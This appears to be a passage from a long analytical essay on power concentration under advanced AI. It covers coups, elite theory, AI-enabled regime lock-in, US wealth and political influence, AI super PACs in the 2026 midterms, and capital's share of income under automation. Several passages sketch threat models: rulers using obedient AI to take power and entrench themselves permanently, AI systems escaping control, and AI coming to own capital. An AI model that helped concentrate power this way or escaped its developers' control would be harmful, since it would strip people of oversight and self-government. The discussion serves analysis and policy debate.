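The figures leave out dictators who died naturally in office or stepped down under their own rules, so they don't mean that two-thirds of all dictators fall to coups. A coup also doesn't always end the regime, because a junta may replace one general with another and stay in power. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014) found in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that fewer than half of leadership changes in autocracies since 1946 also brought down the regime.

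Svolik also explains how some dictators escape this danger. Their allies can't see everything the dictator does, and plotters usually die if a coup fails, so the allies put up with small grabs for power. Each one leaves them slightly weaker, until they can no longer overthrow the dictator, who can then drop them at will. Stalin rose over his colleagues in this way during the 1920s.

AI gives a ruler many opportunities to take power from allies in small steps. The ruler could replace the guards at one ministry with machines, then give an AI system control of one regiment's fuel, and no single step would seem worth a coup. Allies who understood this would try to stop the first step, while they still had soldiers of their own. The transition to machines could therefore be the most dangerous period for the ruler, even if it eventually made the ruler safer than any before.

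### New elites for old

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto thought that no elite lasts. In *The Mind and Society* (1916), he described history as a graveyard of aristocracies. The founders of an elite rise through cunning or force. Their heirs inherit the positions but not the abilities, while capable people accumulate below them. An elite can renew itself by admitting the most capable outsiders. If it keeps them out, they eventually lead a revolt and become the next elite. Pareto called this the circulation of elites.

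Advanced AI could slow the circulation of elites. An heir with no talent for government could leave the thinking to an AI system, and a gifted outsider would have less to offer if machines were better at everything. Elites would then risk less by excluding such outsiders and gain less by admitting them. But this assumes that the heirs stay in control of the machines, which may itself take some ability.

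Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist who knew Pareto's work, studied organisations that officially opposed rule by the few, most importantly Germany's Social Democratic Party. In *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a party with hundreds of thousands of members needs full-time leaders, who learn to negotiate, run the party newspapers and control the money. Ordinary members have jobs and little time, and many are grateful to be led. The leaders become very hard to replace and start to care more about keeping the organisation safe than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

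Organisations have a strong tendency to be ruled by a few leaders, but there are exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union that had two organised parties and whose members regularly voted the leaders out. Printers were well educated and spent a lot of time together outside work, so they could form opinions without the leaders' help. AI advisers might give members of other organisations similar independence, as long as the leaders didn't control the advisers.

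Michels's argument suggests that adding people to a ruling committee would not spread power for long, because an inner group would form within it. Pareto's suggests that another group would eventually replace that one. Pareto's prediction offers some hope to people outside the elite, but it may not hold for a regime run by machines that don't age.

### Could a regime become permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a regime's goals for millions of years. Past regimes ended when leaders died, successors wanted something else, subordinates rebelled or enemies invaded. An AI system could keep following a founder's goals after the founder's death, and its owners could store those goals digitally and restore them if the system's goals changed. Obedient AI systems could also replace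 the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel.

Storing the goals is the easiest part. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year. A single copy would last about 1,000 years on average. If the system keeps three copies, compares them every year and corrects any that differs from the other two, the goals are lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of this is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million, so the goals would last about 330,000 years on average. With five copies, three would have to fail in the same year, and the goals would last about 100 million years.

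This works only if the copies fail independently. It gives no protection against a flaw they all share, or against someone with permission to change them all. It also preserves only the regime's goals, not the power to act on them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore add the conditions that engineers solve alignment and that the regime has enough economic and military strength to defeat any outside challenger. A single country surrounded by equally advanced rivals would not have that strength, even if its AI systems reliably pursued its goals.

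Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Software crosses borders easily, so a state that relies on it is open to hacking from anywhere. Authoritarian states govern largely by fear and loyalty, but AI agents cannot go to prison and can only imitate devotion to a nation or party. Veitch also expects the agents to develop unpredictably. Economic crises would hurt regimes that base their claim to rule on growth, at the same time as automation leaves them with many redundant and angry citizens.

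The disagreement is mainly about alignment. States punish people because people have aims of their own, and a machine that reliably obeyed would not need punishing. The ruler would not care that its loyalty was only an imitation. If alignment fails, Veitch has the stronger case, since a ruler would have armed something that neither threats nor rewards could control. The evidence from current models is too mixed to show whether alignment will succeed.

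Hacking would remain a danger to the ruler even if the AI were perfectly aligned. An army that runs on copies of one model might fail all at once if an enemy found a single flaw, while a human army has to be won over unit by unit. A ruler could reduce this risk by using several models, but would then have to make sure they all kept obeying the same person. Mass unemployment is a weaker threat to a regime that no longer needs workers and can pay them enough to stay at home.

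A regime could also last a long time without being permanent. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for about 74 years with human informers and paper files, and a ruler with imperfect AI might last longer. It would hardly matter to the people living under such a regime whether it lasted a century or a million years.

AI could solve the commitment problem. The drone company's owner could safely give up her keys if the drones obeyed a written agreement that the ruler could not change alone. The committee in *AI 2027* has a similar agreement, the Spec, which no member can change without the others. Such agreements could prevent coups and purges, but they would make a ruling group much harder to remove, because outsiders could no longer wait for its members to fall out. A legislature could require every such agreement to expire after, say, ten years unless voters renewed it. The rule would have to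 be in force before the machines took over the army, since a group that already had a permanent agreement would have no reason to accept it.

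## How does this relate to the wealth and influence concentrated today?

Legislatures would have to pass an expiry rule of this kind, and rich people and AI companies already spend a lot of money trying to influence them. How often they succeed gives some idea of who would have a head start if advanced AI arrived in the next few years.

### Who owns what

The richest 0.1% of American households owned $25.1 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). These roughly 135,000 households average about $186 million each. They own a little over 14% of all household wealth, while the bottom half of households owns about 2.5%. The top 1% owned 31.7% in the third quarter of 2025, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's series began in 1989, according to CBS News.

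The wealth of the top 0.1% grew by $2.6 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, mostly because their shares gained value. The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) puts the growth in their shares and funds at $2.0 trillion. Share prices can rise as soon as investors expect AI to increase profits, long before AI replaces any workers, so people who are already rich get much of the gain early. They would also lose the most money if investors were wrong.

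These figures leave out Social Security, the state pension that most Americans will draw. Catherine, Miller and Sarin (2020), in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, counted the expected payments as wealth and found that the top share of wealth had hardly grown in three decades. Including these payments is fair when comparing living standards, but it matters less for power, because a worker can't sell a future pension, donate it to a campaign or withdraw it in protest, and Congress can cut it.

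Wealth is less concentrated in France than in the United States, though half of France's people still own very little. The *World Inequality Report 2022*, which measures both countries in the same way, put the top 1%'s share of wealth at about 27% in France and 35% in the United States. The bottom half had about 5% in France and 1.5% in the United States. The report's 2026 edition estimates that the richest 0.001% of adults worldwide, fewer than 60,000 people, increased their share of the world's wealth from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6% in 2025. The poorer half of humanity has about 2%.

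Control of AI is more concentrated than wealth in general, because a few companies supply the leading models, the computing power and the chips. So far the sellers of chips and computing power have earned the most. Nvidia made about $120 billion in profit on revenue of about $216 billion in the financial year to January 2026. Amazon's cloud division took in about $129 billion in 2025, compared with about $13 billion for OpenAI, though OpenAI and Anthropic have grown very quickly since.

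### Does wealth become policy?

The best-known attempt to measure this in the United States is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. They estimated support for each change among people at the middle of the income range (the 50th percentile) and near the top (the 90th). They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups were for or against it, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

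A statistical model then estimated how closely policy followed each group's wishes. Bashir (2015), a critic of the study, reprints the main results. A higher number means policy followed the group more closely.

| | Each group on its own | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The influence of average citizens almost disappears once the model includes the other two groups, although they seem to get much of what they want when they are analysed alone. The influence of the affluent hardly falls. The government made a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent Americans favoured it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did.

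Several journalists concluded that the United States was an oligarchy, although Gilens and Page did not use that word for their finding. The affluent citizens in their study were not oligarchs. A household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, as much as two experienced nurses could earn together. Gilens and Page used this group as a stand-in for the very rich, whom ordinary surveys rarely reach.

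Other critics pointed out that the affluent and the middle often agree. Peter Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that the two groups mostly rank the same policies highest, so a government that listened only to the affluent would still give the middle much of what they wanted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups wanted the same outcome on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. If coin tosses had decided those questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in ten. The poor did much worse, since proposals that only they supported passed less than a fifth of the time.

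This agreement also makes the numbers in the table less reliable. A model can separate two groups' influence only by using cases where they want different things, and here the correlation between their views is 0.78 (1 would be a perfect match), even after a correction for survey error. Bashir generated artificial data with the same features, but gave average citizens a real influence of about 0.4 on the table's scale. The method still found essentially none in more than 20% of trials. Bashir estimates that the published result is about 2.5 times as likely if average citizens' true influence is 0.03 as it is if their true influence is 0.41, so the result is only modest evidence that they are powerless.

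Gilens disputed the design of the simulation. He and Page also responded to the counts of who wins, arguing that winning isn't the same as having influence, because people can get the policies they want simply when those with influence want them too. In a later reply, excerpted on Election Law Blog, they repeated that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence over what their government does.

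They are right to distinguish getting the policy you want from influencing it, but their data can't show that average citizens have no influence, because average and affluent citizens so rarely want different policies. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. The data still indicate that affluent Americans probably have more influence than middle-income Americans, that the poor have the least, and that everyone finds it hard to change the status quo. Even when at least 80% of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when the same share of affluent Americans wanted it.

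None of this covers billionaires, whose views may differ more from the public's. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed a small sample of 83 rich people in the Chicago area. Only 35% thought the government should spend whatever was necessary to give all children good public schools, compared with 87% of the general public.

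Donors also find it easier to get meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the request revealed that the members were donors. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it matters most on subjects that few other people ask about. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's old idea that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and gets little public attention. In 2026, AI companies tried to influence Congress publicly and privately.

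### The 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million, with $44.4 million spent by groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million by groups that want lighter ones.

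| Groups | Main donors | What they want | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic | Binding safety rules for leading developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
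| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a New York seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an opponent without getting a friendlier replacement. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

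Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the November election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Her party probably mattered more than any backlash against AI money, since Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House that day. Public First's results also suggest this. The network promoted the same cause through candidates of both parties, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Even more people named other issues, such as the cost of living.

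Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what people think, because they did not involve party candidates. The industry lost 40 of the 41 votes. But many voters may have been worried about noise or electricity bills and had no opinion on who should control AI.

Most voters already know which party they prefer, so political scientists would not have expected the advertising to achieve much in November anyway. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined the results of 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate was zero.

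The money also has uses besides winning close races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, gives small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. This rewards loyal politicians and makes the network look unbeatable. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of the network's power in Congress comes from fear. Win-loss records don't show when a politician never introduces a bill because a super PAC might object. White thinks this fear has now faded, and the next Congress will show whether that is right.

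The $79 million was also only about 0.0003% of the wealth of the top 0.1%, the class the donors belong to. A hundred times as much would still have been only 0.03%. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent, so lack of money didn't hold it back. The midterms show that a few million dollars can't reliably win a seat when the public dislikes the donor, but they are weaker evidence about what a few billion could do.

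### Anthropic's draft bill

Far fewer people see a draft bill than a campaign advertisement. In mid-October, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

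Independent evaluators would check the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They wouldn't need a licence, and the developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The law would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's bill is much weaker and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

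Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that policymakers had wanted to know what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft went to a few offices and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that Congress takes a circulated bill as what a company is asking for. Anthropic also promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

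The court requirement could protect the public as well as the company. In June, officials shut down Anthropic's best models with an order that no judge had reviewed, and a president could use the same power to punish a company for supporting the opposition. But a judge who may act only on an imminent catastrophe could not stop a model whose danger was serious but uncertain, and the dangers of new models are usually uncertain. Conner's proposal of temporary restrictions with court review could deal with both problems if officials could suspend a model immediately for a few weeks but needed a court's approval for anything longer.

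Anthropic agreed to make changes within four days of publication. That fits Schattschneider's idea, although nobody knows how far the draft would have got if it had stayed confidential. Legislators often accept drafts from companies because they lack staff who understand the subject. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, want policymakers to depend less on industry views. The US Congress once had its own source of advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995. A new office could tell members what a clause would do before they endorse it. Requiring publication of any draft a company gives a legislator would also let critics see it without waiting for a leak.

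### Is the United States already an oligarchy?

Krugman (2026) argues in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* that AI is arriving in a country that is already "strongly oligarchic". Had it arrived in the 1950s or 1960s, steeply progressive taxes and strict rules against monopolies would probably have contained much of the damage. Now a few billionaires have enormous wealth and political influence. He calls this concentration both a cause and an effect of policies such as low taxes on capital, but allows that AI might provoke a backlash that reverses the process.

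The economist Daron Acemoglu goes further, telling Fortune that American democracy will not survive if AI keeps destroying jobs and increasing inequality (Angelo (2026), in *The Nobel laureate who cowrote ‘Why Nations Fail’*). He thinks wealth taxes may be necessary but not sufficient, and wants developers to build AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replies that new technology has always led to better jobs. That is a good argument about the past and about AI that leaves some work to people, but it is weaker against advanced AI, which could do most of the new jobs too.

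Whether "oligarchy" is the right word depends on how much a small group must control to count as one. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters uses the term "civil oligarchy" for countries like the United States, where the richest citizens are subject to the law and don't govern, but dominate policy on protecting wealth and income. Tax data fit this narrower claim. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 400 richest Americans paid about 24% of their income in tax between 2018 and 2020, compared with 30% for the population as a whole. The rich may not have caused this lower rate, since many voters also dislike taxes on wealth. There is much less evidence that the rich control policy in all other areas.

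One objection to Krugman's view is that rich people and companies oppose one another. In the midterms, for example, an AI investor and an AI company funded opposite sides. But rivals can still share some interests. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry's main demand was a single national framework to replace differing state laws, and Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some of those laws. Both camps could have opposed a state legislator who wanted stricter local rules.

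Governments can also force companies to obey. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), Joel Kotkin claims that the largest technology companies are far more powerful than Trump or any state except China, and notes that several are each worth more than Italy. But a company's market value is the price of all its future profits, while a country is usually measured by what it produces in one year. Italy can also tax and imprison its residents. The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June shows that even a leading AI company has to comply when the US government orders it to. This is only partly reassuring, because although it shows that company leaders don't rule the government, rule by a few officials who can shut down a company's models without explaining why is not much more democratic.

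Competition may do more to limit private fortunes. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, because competitors copied them and prices fell. If that held for AI, nearly all the benefit would reach customers. But at that rate, if AI added $30 trillion a year to the American economy, roughly doubling it, the innovators would still get $600 billion a year. They might also keep a bigger share than past inventors did. Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, contrasts a market of many small developers and open models with one where a few leaders buy up possible competitors. At present, open models are only months behind the best ones, which limits what developers can charge. Open models don't limit Nvidia's prices in the same way, because their developers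 need chips too.

### Where the break would come

Wealth influences policy today through people who can refuse to cooperate. If AI only gave rich donors more money and better lobbyists, politics would become more unequal but would still work this way. A company could have an AI read every bill in all 50 states and write to every legislator, but it would still need the legislators to vote its way. Some of the people who can refuse work for the companies themselves. Kotkin reports that employees at leading AI companies have given about $2 million to Democrats this year, nearly ten times as much as to Republicans. He also quotes a former head of a Californian business group, who says chief executives go along with this because they "fear their employees".

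A chief executive whose company ran on a thousand AI agents and twenty people would have much less to fear, as would a president who no longer needed most officials and soldiers. At that point, present wealth would be a poor guide to who governs, since power would depend on whose instructions the machines followed. The richest people might be in charge, or a government with an obedient army might be able to take everything they owned.

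Jackson and Woolley warn that growing concentration could leave only "the façade of democracy". One sign of this would be that powerful people no longer had to change their plans when they lost a vote. After its defeats in November, Leading the Future said it was preparing for 2028. For now it has little choice but to keep contesting elections, because only elected politicians can pass the federal law it wants.

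## Would inequality persist if machines did most of the work?

If property law survives the arrival of advanced AI and the machines work for their legal owners, a country's income will still divide into wages and the rent, interest and profit that go to owners of capital. Most households earn wages, while far fewer own much capital. If machines did most of the work, inequality would therefore depend mainly on capital's share of income and on how many people owned any.

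### Why capital has limited its own share

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations unless something like a war interrupts the process. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings, and he thought capital's share of income would rise as they accumulated more of it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast mostly about AI, argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

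When the rich accumulated more capital, they made each unit of it less profitable and raised other people's wages. For example, if a courier firm has ten drivers and ten vans, another ten vans would mostly stand idle. If every firm buys more vans anyway, the rent for a van falls and firms bid up drivers' wages. The owners may then earn less in total from their vans than before.

Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40%, though it recently reached 44% on one American measure. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They also point out that most inventions save labour. Inventors would have less reason to save labour if machines could already replace it.

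### Ten times as much capital

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is 2. The constant-elasticity production function assumes that σ stays the same however much capital there is:

*Y* = [*a* × *K*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

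Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, the function implies that

capital income / labour income = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*K*/*L*)^ρ

More capital per worker lowers this ratio when σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

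If capital's share of income starts at 40%, the ratio of capital's share to labor's is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same, the change in the ratio depends on σ. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of its old value and capital's share drops to about 6%. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio grows by a factor of √10, to about 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68%.

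| Elasticity σ | Capital share | Output | Total wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | +56% | +144% | −76% |
| 1 | 40% | +151% | +151% | +151% |
| 2 | 68% | +248% | +87% | +490% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | +360% | No change | +900% |

With σ at 2, labour's share falls from 60% to 32%, but total wages still rise by about 87% because output is three and a half times as large. Workers would be better off than before but much further behind the owners, so inequality and living standards can rise together.

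In the last row, workers gain nothing from growth. Fortune (2026) describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo with a similar result. Once AI handles every task that growth requires, a person's work is worth only what it would cost to have computers do it, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could even fall if machines became plentiful while land or energy stayed scarce. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people being priced out of necessities in this way.

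### If machines stop needing workers

A self-driving van doesn't need a driver, so its owner can add ten more and earn money from them as long as people have parcels to send. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to similarly push σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, above 1 across the economy. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital, and the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of wealth.

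The Gini coefficient for American incomes before redistribution is 0.42, and for wealth it is 0.75. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in their homes, and an ageing house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more from automation. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%, which puts the Gini coefficient for shares above 0.9. Ownership of start-ups is even more concentrated.

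Small investors also have trouble buying into private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel think the main reason for this growth is that more of a company's value now lies in technology it keeps secret. Large investors can pay experts to examine the technology, but small ones can't, so they offer less for the shares. Trammell has since become more hopeful. In an interview with Patel this year, he said he expected the leading AI companies to sell shares to the public before long, and thought AI could cut the cost of doing so.

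If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini coefficient of 0.95. It could keep growing if the rich continued to save more and earn more. If one family's wealth grows by 7% a year and another's by 4%, the ratio between them increases about fourfold in 50 years and 17-fold in a century. Until now, rising wages have helped poorer families to catch up, and new entrepreneurs have overtaken old fortunes. Neither would help much if machines did the work and founded the companies. Then only reckless spending, bad luck or government policy would reduce a great fortune.

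Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. For about 75 years, they have grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needed workers, a country's income would depend mostly on the capital it already had. Natural resources would help a few countries, but resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries. In the interview, Trammell suggested that poor countries start buying shares in the AI economy now. He would still spend some money on retraining, in case advanced AI takes a long time to arrive.

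### Rising and reaching 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal, but disputes that the share will approach 100%. That would require either labour to become worthless or capital to grow without limit. Capital could grow without limit only if its return always covered both the value it loses each year and the minimum that savers demand for waiting.

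The worked example with σ at 2 shows how accumulation could stop while workers still receive part of the country's income. Suppose capital is worth three years' output at the start, so that it earns about 13% a year. Wear and tear takes 5 percentage points of this, and savers require another 3, so they keep building while capital earns more than 8%. Each addition lowers the return, which reaches 8% when the country has nine times its initial capital. Accumulation stops there, with two-thirds of all income going to capital and a third to workers.

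Albrecht adds that AI equipment loses value unusually fast, because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. If the equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, it has to earn 33% a year. The progress that makes machines better substitutes for workers therefore also makes them more expensive to own.

The rapid obsolescence of chips may slow the rise in capital's share, but it is a weak reason to expect a permanent limit. A chip becomes obsolete because the next one does more work for the same money, so owners can afford more and more machine labour. If progress stopped, chips would become obsolete more slowly, and investors would need a lower return. A permanent limit would have to come from something else, such as a shortage of land or a job that only people can do.

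Trammell and Patel answered some critics in notes added to their essay in January. They define full automation as a state in which machines could make every good or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages might be very high. This brings them closer to Albrecht on living standards, though they still expect labour's share of income to become tiny. For questions of power, it may not matter much whether capital receives 80% or 100% of income, because at 80% a few large shareholders could still receive more than all workers together.

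Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which capital's share falls to zero instead. This happens if people remain essential to production, as in the first row of the table, but there is far more capital. Jones, also an economist, suggests it would also happen if machines replaced people perfectly and became as plentiful as air, since nobody pays for air. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that nobody would pay workers in the second case either, because free machines could do everything workers can.

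Séb Krier of Google DeepMind finds such long-range forecasts useful for seeing what could happen, but doubts that they tell people enough to act decisively now. Albrecht reports that Krier also thinks an economy would have no labour share only if conditions were exactly right. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Krier says that such predictions rest on many assumptions, any of which could change the result. Ten independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have only about a 35% chance of all being true, which is a good reason to distrust any detailed picture of the next century, including one in which everybody still has a well-paid job.

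Krier has also defended the idea that comparative advantage would keep people employed. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 contracts or 100 care plans, and a person can write one contract or ten care plans. The system is better at both, but the person's disadvantage is smaller in care plans, so total output rises if the person writes those and the system writes more contracts. But the system can write ten care plans in six minutes, so if it costs 50 cents an hour to run, nobody will pay the person more than five cents for that hour's work. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a response to this kind of argument, raises the question of how people who own no capital would then survive.

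### Would people still pay for people?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, is sceptical for other reasons. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. Machines took over the farm work, and people found better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects this to happen again, because people want other people as artists, lovers and podcasters, even if a machine is technically better.

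Trammell accepts in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that this argument could work in theory. The number of people stays roughly fixed while machines make more and more of everything else. Someone with a warehouse full of cars and clothes would rather buy a concert ticket than fill a second warehouse. If everyone reached that point, musicians could end up with most of the economy's income, even though people can live without music.

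He doubts it will happen, mainly because inventors keep finding new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend nearly all their money on singers. A thousand years later, people buy cars and phones, and singers still earn a tiny share of income. In the United States, wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of national output. AI could invent new goods much faster than people have.

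Human concerts would also compete for people's time with entertainment that only machines can provide. If that entertainment were good enough, concerts would lose their audience even if tickets were free. Trammell also expects a growing share of wealth to belong to people who would rather build another data centre than hire another musician. And if human performance did keep a large share of income, a few stars might receive most of it.

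Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks concerts are the wrong example. He told Patel that a machine could do most of a doctor's tasks and patients might still pay extra for a human to deliver the diagnosis. In one of his experiments, people offered much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI. When they learned that 500 copies existed, they offered much less for the human print but about as much as before for the AI one. Imas suggests that buyers value a connection with the artist, and that copying weakens it. But an art print is a small purchase, and he says economists lack the data to tell how much people would pay for human contact across the economy.

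Thompson also asks why inequality would matter if everyone had everything they wanted. Mowshowitz would happily accept a world in which other people owned galaxies, as long as he and his family lived well and didn't die. He worries that enough wealth becomes power, which could then threaten that life.

Thompson and Mowshowitz also doubt that present ownership would survive. Thompson finds it odd that AI could do everything and still obey people under the property laws of 2025. Mowshowitz lists several assumptions that the forecast depends on, including that AI systems don't come to own the capital themselves. Trammell and Patel don't fully answer this objection, because they set out to explore what would happen if capital drove growth and people still owned it. If those assumptions fail, owning shares today would have little bearing on who ends up rich.

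### What the job market shows so far

The worked example does not show how soon σ might rise above 1, and current employment data give little sign of it. In a discussion with Patel in the first half of 2026, Imas said that any effect of AI was barely visible in the Budget Lab at Yale's data on the whole American labour market. Hiring of junior software developers was somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior ones had, if anything, increased. He said the employment rate among Americans of prime working age was at its highest since 2000.

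A Brookings research review describes a study by Iscenko and Millet (2026), who found that job advertisements had fallen more in occupations where AI can do more of the work. But the fall began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and they think it fits the rise in interest rates better than the spread of AI. Other work in the review reached similar results.

This evidence counts against the claim that AI had already caused mass unemployment, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of advanced AI. Imas was speaking before GPT-6 Astra came out, and companies take time to reorganise around a new technology. The studies also look at existing occupations, so they can miss new jobs and jobs that companies never create. Economists even disagree about whether labour's share of income has fallen over the past few decades. Imas cites research suggesting that changes in accounting explain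 the apparent decline.

Employment could also stay high while pay falls. Between about 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with automatic exchanges. According to Imas, the operators found other work, but mostly at lower wages. He fears a slow process like this partly because governments react quickly to a sudden rise in unemployment but may never react to a gradual loss of income.

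*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) argues that governments should start acting before they know whether AI will eliminate many jobs, slowly reshape them or create new ones. A government can start collecting better data at once, but a high tax on capital could do real damage if the economy still depended on labour.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel want a high and progressive tax on capital, preferably a worldwide one. They accept that it would slow growth more than it would today, because growth in an automated economy depends on how much people save. They still favour it because they see hardly any other way to limit inequality. Taxes on large inheritances might do less harm than other taxes on capital. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing it affects their saving less.

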